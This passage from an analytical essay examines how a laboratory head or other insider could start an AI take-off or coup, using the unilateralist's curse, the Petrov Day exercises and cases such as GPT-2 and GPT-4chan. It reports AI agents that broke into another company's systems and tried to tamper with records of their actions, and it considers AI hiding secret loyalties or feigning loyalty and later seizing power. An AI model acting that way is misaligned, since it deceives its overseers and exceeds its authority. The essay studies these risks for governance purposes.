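In 2025, the third step would have been very hard to keep secret, because it required a lot of technical work that other staff would probably have noticed. Forethought expects automated research to change this, since the AI could do the work and few people would be watching. The argument is therefore weak while people still do most of the research, but becomes stronger as AI takes over more of it.

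The danger also depends on how far ahead the laboratory is. If several companies have equally capable AI, they can inspect one another's models, and a government can buy from more than one of them. The danger is much greater if one project is so far ahead that nobody else could recognise a hidden loyalty in its models. Detection methods may improve, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not claim that concealment will necessarily succeed.

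A leader who has replaced the staff with AI must also trust it. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests, which would make them unreliable in a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a leader might carry out a coup with AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and that the AI might later take power for itself. This risk should discourage a sensible leader, but it doesn't make other people safer if a leader goes ahead anyway.

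Starting a take-off would be easier than seizing a country. A coup needs AI in the armed forces or a private supply of weapons, whereas automated AI research needs only a data centre, which the laboratory already has. Long before anyone had built a robot army, a laboratory head who could replace researchers with AI could continue a project that all of them had refused to work on.

### The head of a laboratory

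The head of a laboratory is also an insider, and the most powerful one. An employee who wants to misuse a model has to get past the company's controls, while the head can often change them. Executives can decide which projects receive chips, and they can demand unrestricted access to models by saying they need it for their work.

The head of a laboratory poses a rogue programmer problem when they break a limit that other developers have agreed on, or overrule the laboratory's own researchers. A head who did either would probably be mistaken or amoral rather than malicious. Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, an AI researcher, thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will get ahead. A head with that fear can break an agreement while thinking it is the safer choice. Many of a head's dangerous decisions would not count as a rogue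 programmer problem, such as openly training a risky model with the support of the board and staff, because the organisation is then acting as a whole.

Employees at several leading companies told Mills that their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The delay is better evidence than the statements, but it was voluntary.

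It is also harder to establish what the head of a laboratory has done, because a company is badly placed to investigate the person who runs it. After the February change to Grok, Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved at any point. Platformer notes that people had long wondered whether Musk or his lieutenants interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons. Babuschkin may well have been right, but outsiders had only the company's word for it.

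### Whether automation weakens the checks

A laboratory head who wants to act secretly today still needs other people, and any of them might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If n people know, the chance that the project stays secret is 0.95^n, which is 0.6 per cent for 100 people, 60 per cent for ten and 86 per cent for three. In practice the risks would not be independent, since a leader would choose loyal colleagues, but the number of people who have to know still matters a great deal.

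Laboratory staff do talk, as shown by the two dozen people behind Mills's article and the three Anthropic researchers who spoke publicly in September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. But they were warning about a general danger that the companies acknowledge. Exposing a particular secret project takes more courage, and the whistleblower has to know that the project exists.

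Automation reduces the number of potential witnesses, but not yet by much, because most R&D work still needs close human involvement. If AI could do nearly all of that work alone, a project that now needs a hundred people might need three.

Code review faces a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers now write eight times as much code as before, and if they review it at their old speed, they can read only an eighth of it. AI can review the rest, perhaps more patiently than a person would, but whoever controls the reviewing model could weaken the review. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the research gradually lose the expertise to see when something is wrong.

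Laboratories already have trouble supervising their own AI. Chan and colleagues describe the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete separate security tests. Without being told to, the agents began working together, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. If a laboratory can miss such activity when nobody intends it, it might also miss agents working for an insider.

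Large training runs should remain visible for longer than most other activities, because they leave less computing time for everyone else and data-centre staff would see them. The head of a laboratory could give an innocent explanation for a run, but would still have to explain it. This check does not cover models that are already trained, and it weakens as training becomes more efficient. At the recent pace, training a model of the same ability takes a quarter of the compute after nine months, although by then better models exist.

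Automation could also create a new check, because AI workers can refuse orders. Forethought recommends training them to follow the law, to reject requests to add secret loyalties or get around security, and to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. If this worked reliably, the head of a laboratory might find an AI workforce harder to corrupt than a human one. But copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy follows an improper instruction, nearly all the others probably would too. The head may also have a lot of influence over that training.

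Restricting access to a powerful model leaves fewer people who might steal or misuse it, but also fewer who know what it can do and could object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think giving a dangerous capability to a single person or group is the worst arrangement for preventing coups, and they recommend sharing it with several independent bodies that can watch one another. OpenAI took a small step in this direction with its Astra model. It planned to offer the model's strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

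If companies instead keep their best models entirely to themselves, as some of their staff now suggest, the assembler's task will become harder. The insider's advantage over outsiders will grow, and fewer of them will be able to tell how large it is.

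## How the risk grows with the number of people able to act

A single defector could be enough to start a take-off, so the risk depends on how many people can act as well as on how trustworthy each one is. This is true even if they all mean well.

### Why the most optimistic person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

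In their model, the step has a true value V*, which is the same whoever takes it and which nobody knows. Each of N people forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V* is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly thinks the step is worth taking is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The group avoids the mistake only if all N people get it right, so the chance that at least one person acts is

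P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the step. Bostrom and colleagues point out that with only four people, the chance that at least one wrongly takes the step reaches about 50 per cent. The table applies the same formula to larger groups and more harmful steps.

| People able to act | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
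|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 74% |

Nobody in the model is biased, since errors are as likely to be too low as too high, and the group's average estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the size of the group. It averages about 1.2 standard deviations among five people, 1.9 among 20 and 3.2 among a thousand. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much. Bostrom and colleagues call their version the unilateralist's curse.

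Bostrom and colleagues give several real cases. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it, although every government that knew the mechanism had kept it secret. The staff believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing was a mistake. The case is close to the circumvention claim, because the staff put together a design that other people had invented and wanted to keep secret.

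The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's cooperation, because the person who thinks least of it can stop it. An agreement to limit AI that takes effect only once every developer has signed is open to both problems, because the developer most sceptical of the agreement can keep it from starting and the one most optimistic about AI can break it later.

### The principle of conformity

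Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people in this position who are acting for the common good. Each person should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group's bias would disappear if everyone did the same. The paper describes three ways to do this.

The first is to share evidence and reasoning. This is difficult when the people involved don't know who the others are, and sometimes sharing spreads the information it was meant to help contain. For example, an inventor who wanted to ask every researcher who might have found a dangerous training method whether to publish it would have to describe the method to them, which would itself be publishing it. People may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

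The second is for each person to allow for the curse by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower. Bostrom and colleagues work out how high an estimate should be before a person acts, assuming that V* is itself drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. If V* is −1, four people who use the threshold of 1 reduce the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts from 50 to 9 per cent. At least one of them would still take a step worth +1 about 94 per cent of the time, so they would miss few opportunities of that size.

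The third approach is to let the group decide while keeping one's own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought"). People might follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can imagine a vote and act only if most of the others would probably approve. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias towards acting. With five people and a V* of −1, the group would act wrongly 58 per cent of the time if everyone acts alone, 16 per cent if the tallest person decides, and 3 per cent if the majority decides.

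It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't take the step only because they thought it harmful and so never acquired the means. This is a serious problem for AI, because a researcher who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build may have refused to join a leading laboratory, and a vote among its staff would exclude that person. The staff would probably also err towards building, which would make the curse worse than the model implies.

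The principle is meant for the mistaken researcher, who wants to do good but has misjudged how. Learning that 999 equally competent people think a release is harmful gives that researcher a strong reason to doubt their own view. It gives an amoral person no reason to hold back, because they want credit or money whether or not the release is good for everyone. Other people's restraint might even encourage an amoral person, since nobody else will claim the credit first. A malicious person may agree with the 999 that the release is harmful and go ahead for that reason.

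Conformity could also protect people who are doing wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that a mafia cartel would last longer if each boss deferred to the rest. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. An employee who exposed a laboratory head's secret project might be in the same position. To avoid this problem, they propose including outsiders in the imagined vote. That seems right, although an employee could then justify almost any leak by choosing suitable outsiders.

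### How much the curse matters in practice

A sufficiently rational person with a favourable impression of a step would consider what the others' inaction implies before taking it. The person's own decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others presumably judged the step harmful. That is a good reason to hold back. But if everyone holds back for this reason whatever they think, their inaction is no longer evidence of what they think, and each person has only their own judgement to go on. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer solved a similar puzzle about unanimous juries in 1998. In one solution, each person with a favourable impression decides at random whether to act.

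Suppose there are 15 people, the step is as likely to be good as bad, the possible harm and benefit are equal, and each person's impression is right 75 per cent of the time. If they all act on their impressions, somebody will take the step 99 per cent of the time when it is harmful. In the rational solution, each person with a favourable impression acts with a probability of about 15 per cent, which lowers that figure to 43 per cent. Adding more people doesn't raise it further. It levels off at 42 per cent, or at 12 per cent if the harm is large enough that people want to be 70 per cent sure before acting. Rational people therefore avoid much of the curse, but a majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

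Some people do reason like this. Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues found in 2003 that firms bidding in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse well. But those firms bid repeatedly and lose money when they bid too much, while a rogue programmer may act only once. The programmer also needs a rough idea of N to do the calculation. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. A programmer who thinks nobody else has had the same idea would see no need to allow for the curse.

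Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions already control much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such dangers. Markets even benefit from entrepreneurs who overrate their ideas, because a few turn out to be right. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

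His argument explains why the curse rarely causes disasters in ordinary research and why a sudden take-off would be different. Other people try a new optimizer and drop it if it fails, much as trials screen out bad drugs. Once someone starts a take-off, there may be no later chance to correct the mistake. Armstrong adds that people disagree more about extreme risks because they have little data and must rely on models. In the example of five people and a V* of −1, doubling the spread of errors raises the chance that someone wrongly acts from 58 to 84 per cent.

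*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act alone, such as Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, have done far more good than harm. It adds that most people already feel strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, so another reason to conform would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle of conformity. In the 2013 version, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest that the curse may have done good by offsetting too much deference, or that humanity made one large bet on science and was lucky.

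The objection is persuasive in most of life, but history is a poor guide to acts that nobody can undo. One commenter on the essay observes that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could decide humanity's fate. The essay makes an exception for weapons technology, saying that people understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. If advanced AI is similar, amoral and malicious people will account for most of the risk. The principle of conformity would then do little good, but the number of people able to act would matter as much as before.

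### The chance that somebody acts

The same formula can cover all three motives if q is the chance that a given person acts for any reason during some period, such as a year. The chance that at least one of N people acts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With 20 people and a q of 1 per cent, this is 18 per cent. It is 63 per cent with either a thousand people and a q of 0.1 per cent or ten thousand people and a q of 0.01 per cent. The values of q here and in the rest of this calculation are illustrations, not estimates.

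The last two results match because, when q is small, the chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of people who act, N multiplied by q. If a group becomes ten times as large, each member has to be about a tenth as likely to act for the risk to stay the same. To keep the chance below 5 per cent, q must be under about one in 390 for 20 people and under about one in 195,000 for 10,000 people, a level of reliability that no screening process is likely to confirm.

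The risk also grows with time, as it does with the number of people. If 20 people each have a 1 per cent chance per year of acting, the chance of at least one act in five years is 63 per cent. Differences between people matter less than one might expect. If 19 of the 20 would never act and the other has a 20 per cent chance per year, the chance of at least one act in a year is 20 per cent instead of 18.

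#### When people influence one another

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but researchers who read the same papers and work in the same offices do not. Suppose a thousand people have an average q of 0.1 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that somebody acts is 63 per cent. Now suppose q depends on whether some argument for acting spreads among them. If the argument has an even chance of spreading, and each person's q is 0.2 per cent if it does and zero otherwise, the chance that somebody acts falls to 43 per cent. If the argument has only a one in ten chance of spreading, and q is 1 per cent if it does and zero otherwise, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

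Shared influences therefore make an act less likely for a given average q, but they also make any acts more likely to happen together. In the last example, about ten people would act at roughly the same time if the argument spread, and a safeguard able to stop one of them might not stop ten. Influence can also raise q. Someone who thinks another person is bound to act soon may see little harm in going first, and this reasoning becomes more convincing as more people are able to act. Laboratory heads who keep building because they fear less responsible competitors reason in much the same way.

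#### When two people must agree

If the act takes two people, the chance that it happens depends on whether they can choose each other. The table compares this chance when one person is enough, when any two willing people can find each other, and when each person has one assigned partner who must also be willing.

| People | q | One is enough | Any two | Assigned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
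| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 26% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 26% | 0.005% |

Requiring a second person, who can be anyone in the group, helps only moderately in a large group because there are so many possible accomplices. In practice it would help more than the table shows, since willing people have to find each other without alerting anyone else. Requiring an assigned partner reduces the chance by a factor of more than a thousand in the larger groups, but only if the partners decide independently. Suppose a willing person could persuade their partner half the time. The chance for a thousand people would then be 22 per cent if only one partner in each pair might try to persuade the other, and 39 per cent if either might.

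### How many people could start a take-off

The number of people who could start a take-off, N, depends on what a take-off requires. If it requires a frontier computing cluster, only a handful of people could start it, mainly the heads of the leading companies and a few senior staff. If access to a laboratory's models and code is enough, thousands of employees could. If a new kind of AI needs very little compute, N could reach the tens of thousands that Byrnes expects.

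Most attempts would fail, so the chance that somebody tries must be multiplied by the chance that an attempt works. The table uses low values of N for each case. Like the values of q, the chances of success are invented to show how the calculation works. They are set highest for people with a frontier cluster and lowest for outsiders, because outsiders lack compute.

| What a take-off requires | People | q | Somebody tries | An attempt works | Both |
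|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier cluster | 20 | 1% | 18% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Insider access | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Little compute | 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 0.1% | 0.06% |

With these numbers, the smallest group is the most dangerous, even though an attempt is much more likely in the larger groups. But this order depends on the chance of success. If somebody published a cheap method for getting close to superintelligence, an outsider's attempt might work 10 per cent of the time, and the figure in the last row would rise to 6.3 per cent. The danger from outsiders therefore depends much more on whether such a method exists than on how many outsiders there are.

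Multiplying at the end assumes that attempts succeed or fail together. This is reasonable if the main obstacle is the distance to take-off, which is the same for everyone. If AI is several major discoveries away from improving itself quickly, a hundred attempts will fail as surely as one. But if success depends on each person's skill or luck, the attempts are independent. With a hundred attempts that each have a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 1 per cent if they succeed or fail together and 63 per cent if they are independent.

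A shorter distance to take-off would probably raise all three numbers. Attempts would be more likely to work, a lead would be more tempting because it would be worth more, and better tools would let more people try. If N, q and the chance of success all doubled in the insider row, the result would rise from 0.6 to 2.0 per cent. The increase would be less than eightfold because somebody would then almost certainly try, leaving little room for that probability to rise further.

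### The Petrov Day exercises

There is little direct evidence about q, but the online forum LessWrong has run exercises in which any one of many people could do damage. They take place on the anniversary of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack.

*Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) describes the first exercise, in which about 125 trusted users received codes that could take down the site's front page for a day. None of them used their code, but 18 other users submitted codes that didn't work, so some people were willing to try. One commenter noted that 4 or 5 per cent of people give absurd answers in opinion polls. If each of the 125 had had a 4 per cent chance of entering their code, the chance of the front page staying up would have been less than 1 per cent. It probably stayed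 up in large part because the organisers chose people they trusted, which is mildly encouraging about laboratory staff but not about outsiders, whom nobody selects.

The following year, the organisers sent codes to 270 users, and the front page went down within hours, according to *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020). Someone posing as an administrator had messaged the user responsible, telling him that he had to enter his code to keep the site up. He had no wish to do harm and had not misjudged the value of taking the site down. The deception in effect gave someone without a code the ability to take the site down. A laboratory that counts only its authorised staff as able to act would leave out anyone who could trick one of them.

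*Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) reports that 200 people received codes, half on LessWrong and half on the Effective Altruism Forum, and that neither site was taken down. But only 30 of the LessWrong recipients and 70 of the Effective Altruism Forum recipients opened the email. In 2022, the organisers let users act anonymously and lowered the reputation score needed to press the button as the day went on. The front page went down twice, the first time because a programming error let users with a score of zero press the button.

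| Year | People able to act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 125 code holders | Front page stayed up |
| 2020 | 270 code holders | One, deceived, took it down |
| 2021 | 200 code holders, 100 of whom opened the email | Both sites stayed up |
| 2022 | A growing number, 1,504 by the second shutdown | Front page went down twice |
| 2023 | 181 users offered a link to override a vote | 31 clicked |
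| 2024 | 10 players with a launch button | Nobody launched |

In the first three years, one code holder in 595 took a site down, or 0.17 per cent. At that rate, a thousand people would have an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one act. But the rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.9 per cent, which gives a thousand people between a 4 per cent chance and near certainty. Some people also took part in more than one year, and some never saw their codes.

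The exercises are also a poor test of the unilateralist's curse. A commenter pointed out in 2019 that pressing the button did only harm, so people had no reason to disagree about whether it would be good. The commenter suggested that the organisers donate $10,000 to charity if somebody pressed it, which would give well-meaning people a reason to do so. The organisers also promised to name anyone who used a code in the first two years, and according to the 2021 retrospective, pressing the button could affect someone's job prospects. A rogue programmer, however, might expect to stay anonymous or to become famous. Several commenters added that Petrov had resisted pressure from others, whereas the exercise rewarded people for giving in to it.

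The 2023 exercise came closer to a real disagreement. Users voted on which virtue Petrov Day should celebrate, then received a link that would let them replace the majority's choice with their own. *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023) reports that 17 per cent of those who got the link clicked it. At that rate, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one person in a group of 20 would click. One user reasoned that the winning virtue probably lacked a true majority and that a neglected one might deserve the attention. The first person to click did so within two minutes, almost by instinct, and soon regretted it.

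The stakes in 2023 were trivial, which probably explains much of the higher rate, but low stakes alone don't make people act. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold, 2024) describes a game in which ten players on two sides each had a launch button and incentives that favoured using it. They could talk to one another, and about halfway through they promised to tell the other side if anyone on their own side launched. Nobody launched, but ten people are too few to rule out even a q of 20 per cent.

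## Whether agreed norms have restrained individuals

The number of people able to start a take-off matters less if nearly all of them keep to limits that their colleagues have agreed on. A consensus norm has no legal force, but colleagues can uphold it in four ways. They can dissuade someone who is thinking of breaking it. They can refuse to supply help, money or equipment, which Carlson calls social ostracism and proposes as one remedy when an AI developer breaks a contract. Anyone who learns of the plan can alert an employer or a government, which can then step in. Afterwards, the profession can punish the offender with public criticism, lost jobs or rejected papers.

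Persuasion may work on a mistaken person and punishment on an amoral one, but a malicious person will probably respond to neither. To stop a malicious person, colleagues would have to withhold something that person needs, or discover the plan in time to alert someone with more power. If nobody can undo the act, punishment helps only by deterring people.

### The Asilomar principles

Carlson's example of a consensus that a rogue programmer might break is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 short statements from a conference in California. In 2019, Carlson counted 1,273 AI workers among the signatories. The total, including people outside the field, has since reached 5,720. The signatories include Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, who have all since run companies that aim to build AGI or superintelligence.

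Principle 22 is the closest to the rogue programmer problem. It says that AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It does not forbid building such systems, and the principles do not define these measures, appoint anyone to check them or set a penalty for ignoring them. Principle 5 calls on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and principle 18 says that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.

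Such broad wording makes a breach hard to identify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. Defence work need not involve lethal autonomous weapons, however, so the companies did not clearly break principle 18. They are also racing to automate AI research, though each can point to safety measures that it considers strict.

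No signatory appears to have faced any penalty under the principles. Carlson compared them to a letter of intent, a first step towards a more binding agreement, but nine years later AI developers have not made one. Someone about to make a decisive advance could sign all 23 principles and still go ahead without feeling they had done anything wrong.

### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to automate spam and fake news. It released increasingly large versions over nine months, starting with 124 million parameters and reaching the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right, but thought the field would eventually need norms about publication. Other developers had not agreed to this limit in advance, but some then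 adopted it, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. Two attempts by students are well documented. Both used computing time that Google provided free to researchers, but only one ended in a release.

Connor Leahy, working alone, spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on his copy of GPT-2. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes his essays at length, he announced that he would publish it on 1 July, wrote 11,000 words explaining why, and invited readers to prove him wrong. Three OpenAI employees talked to him for an hour. He found them open and respectful but still planned to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. He was convinced by the argument that somebody would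 eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2 itself.

This is the clearest case of persuasion restraining an individual AI developer, but it was a weak test because Leahy, without a working copy, had little to give up. His copy was much worse than the original. In *Addendum*, he reports that it scored 43.8, 109.5 and 202.3 at predicting three standard collections of text, where lower is better. OpenAI's model scored 18.7, 8.6 and 36.5. A commenter on the forum post suspected that declining to release a failed copy was just the most flattering choice left. That may be unfair, because Leahy thought the faults were easy to fix and that even a flawed copy would save somebody else computing time.

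Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their copy of GPT-2 in August, soon after OpenAI published a version with 774 million parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the computing time at about $50,000 and noted that the two students had never worked on language models before. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because a great many people could copy it, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text.

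Gokaslan and colleagues had tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success. Leahy got OpenAI's attention almost immediately because he had publicly announced a release date. Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the announcement. Persuasion works only if somebody finds the person in time, and a person who makes no announcement is easy to miss.

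Google could have made its free computing time conditional on not releasing the model. It did not ask Leahy for formal qualifications or an elaborate application. The Brown team thanked Google for computing time and added that Google's support did not imply endorsement of the team's views. Google could therefore have refused to help either project, but nothing suggests that it considered doing so.

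When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated people could rebuild language models without its help. Its restraint probably kept a full-sized model from the public for about six months. Most of the groups that could have released one sooner chose not to, but a single release was enough to end the delay, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

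Leahy's case shows that a person who agrees to a norm may not still follow it a year later. In July 2020, he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. He has since changed direction again. According to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*, he is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the extinction risk from superintelligence.

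### GPT-4chan

EleutherAI published the model GPT-J in 2021. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained it further on more than three million threads from a section of the message board 4chan known for racist and other hateful posts. The Gradient (2022) reports that bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, then wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days without identifying themselves as bots. On 3 June 2022, Kilcher released a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

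Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, publicly alerted a Hugging Face employee within hours. The company first limited access to the model and then removed it, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times and posted copies elsewhere. Oakden-Rayner received a wave of transphobic abuse for raising the alarm, which Kilcher condemned. Such abuse might make the next person hesitate to speak up.

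Hugging Face could have acted earlier, because Kilcher had contacted the company about releasing the model. An employee later wrote that it probably should have asked him to wait until it could restrict downloads. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in a message quoted by Fortune (2022) that staff would probably also have discouraged Kilcher from posting on 4chan if he had asked them. Nobody knows whether he would have listened, but asking him to delay would have taken the company almost no effort.

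Later in June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model. By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. The signatories admitted that the AI community had no norms for developing and releasing such models responsibly, so Kilcher had broken an unwritten expectation that many researchers shared. Some who disliked what he did also disliked the statement. Dustin Tran of Google Brain, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, said a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

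The condemnation seems to have harmed Kilcher little. The video became the fifth most watched on his channel, although he earned no advertising money from it. His Hugging Face profile lists a later paper and membership of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. Someone whose income depends on a university or a company might have suffered more. Criticism from experts can be good publicity for a person who already has an audience, and an amoral person who wants attention might even welcome it.

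Developers still disagree about when to release a model. The French company Mistral, which received the lowest safety grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers. Mistral sees a risk in letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. An individual who releases a dangerous model can therefore find respectable support for doing so.

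### Calls for a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. BusinessWorld reported more than 1,800 signatures by the end of the following week, as well as complaints from four experts whose work the letter cited. The total eventually reached 31,810.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after incorporating xAI, which began training its own models that year. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April that his company was not training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter, so the letter was probably not the reason. Most of the signatories had no large training run to stop, and their agreement could not bind the few people who had one.

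The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 106,000 people had signed it by April 2026. A prohibition would mean binding law, so the signatories were no longer relying on developers to restrain themselves.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, the people in the best position to stop a dangerous project. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They warn that AI capabilities might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort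 to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

None of the signatories promises to refuse any kind of work, so an employee can sign the statement and keep automating AI research. The statement may still make it easier to raise the alarm. John Schulman, a signatory who is chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish common knowledge, meaning that each employee knows that many others share the concern and that the others know it too. But 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, nearly a quarter, did not give their names, even though the request was moderate and some of their own bosses had endorsed it. Fewer people would probably be willing to expose a colleague or an employer than to sign by name.

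### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a more definite rule than any of these statements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to stop training if a model's abilities reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this rule with a more flexible set of responses. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

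The reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. However, the change removes most of the promise's value, because at the dangerous point where the company promised to pause, pausing would be expensive and competitors would usually be moving ahead. Anthropic announced the change openly, so it withdrew from the norm rather than secretly breaching it. By March, company policy might have allowed an employee to continue a risky training run past the threshold, which it had prohibited in January.

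Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned about the same competition. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that he thought both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety.

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a more direct attempt at punishment, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of weakening its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the statement appeared a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, so the organisers may have hoped to deny the company money as well as respect. The signatories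 range from Nate Soares, MIRI's president, to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported over 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will lose investors or recruits because of the statement. The critics are punishing the company partly for abandoning a strict public promise, so the statement could also have the unwanted effect of convincing competitors that it is safer never to make one.

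### Secrecy about nuclear fission

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939, with more obvious stakes. They had just learned that a uranium nucleus can undergo fission, or split in two. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each fission released more than one neutron, the neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. On 2 February, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists keep such results unpublished so that Germany could not use them.

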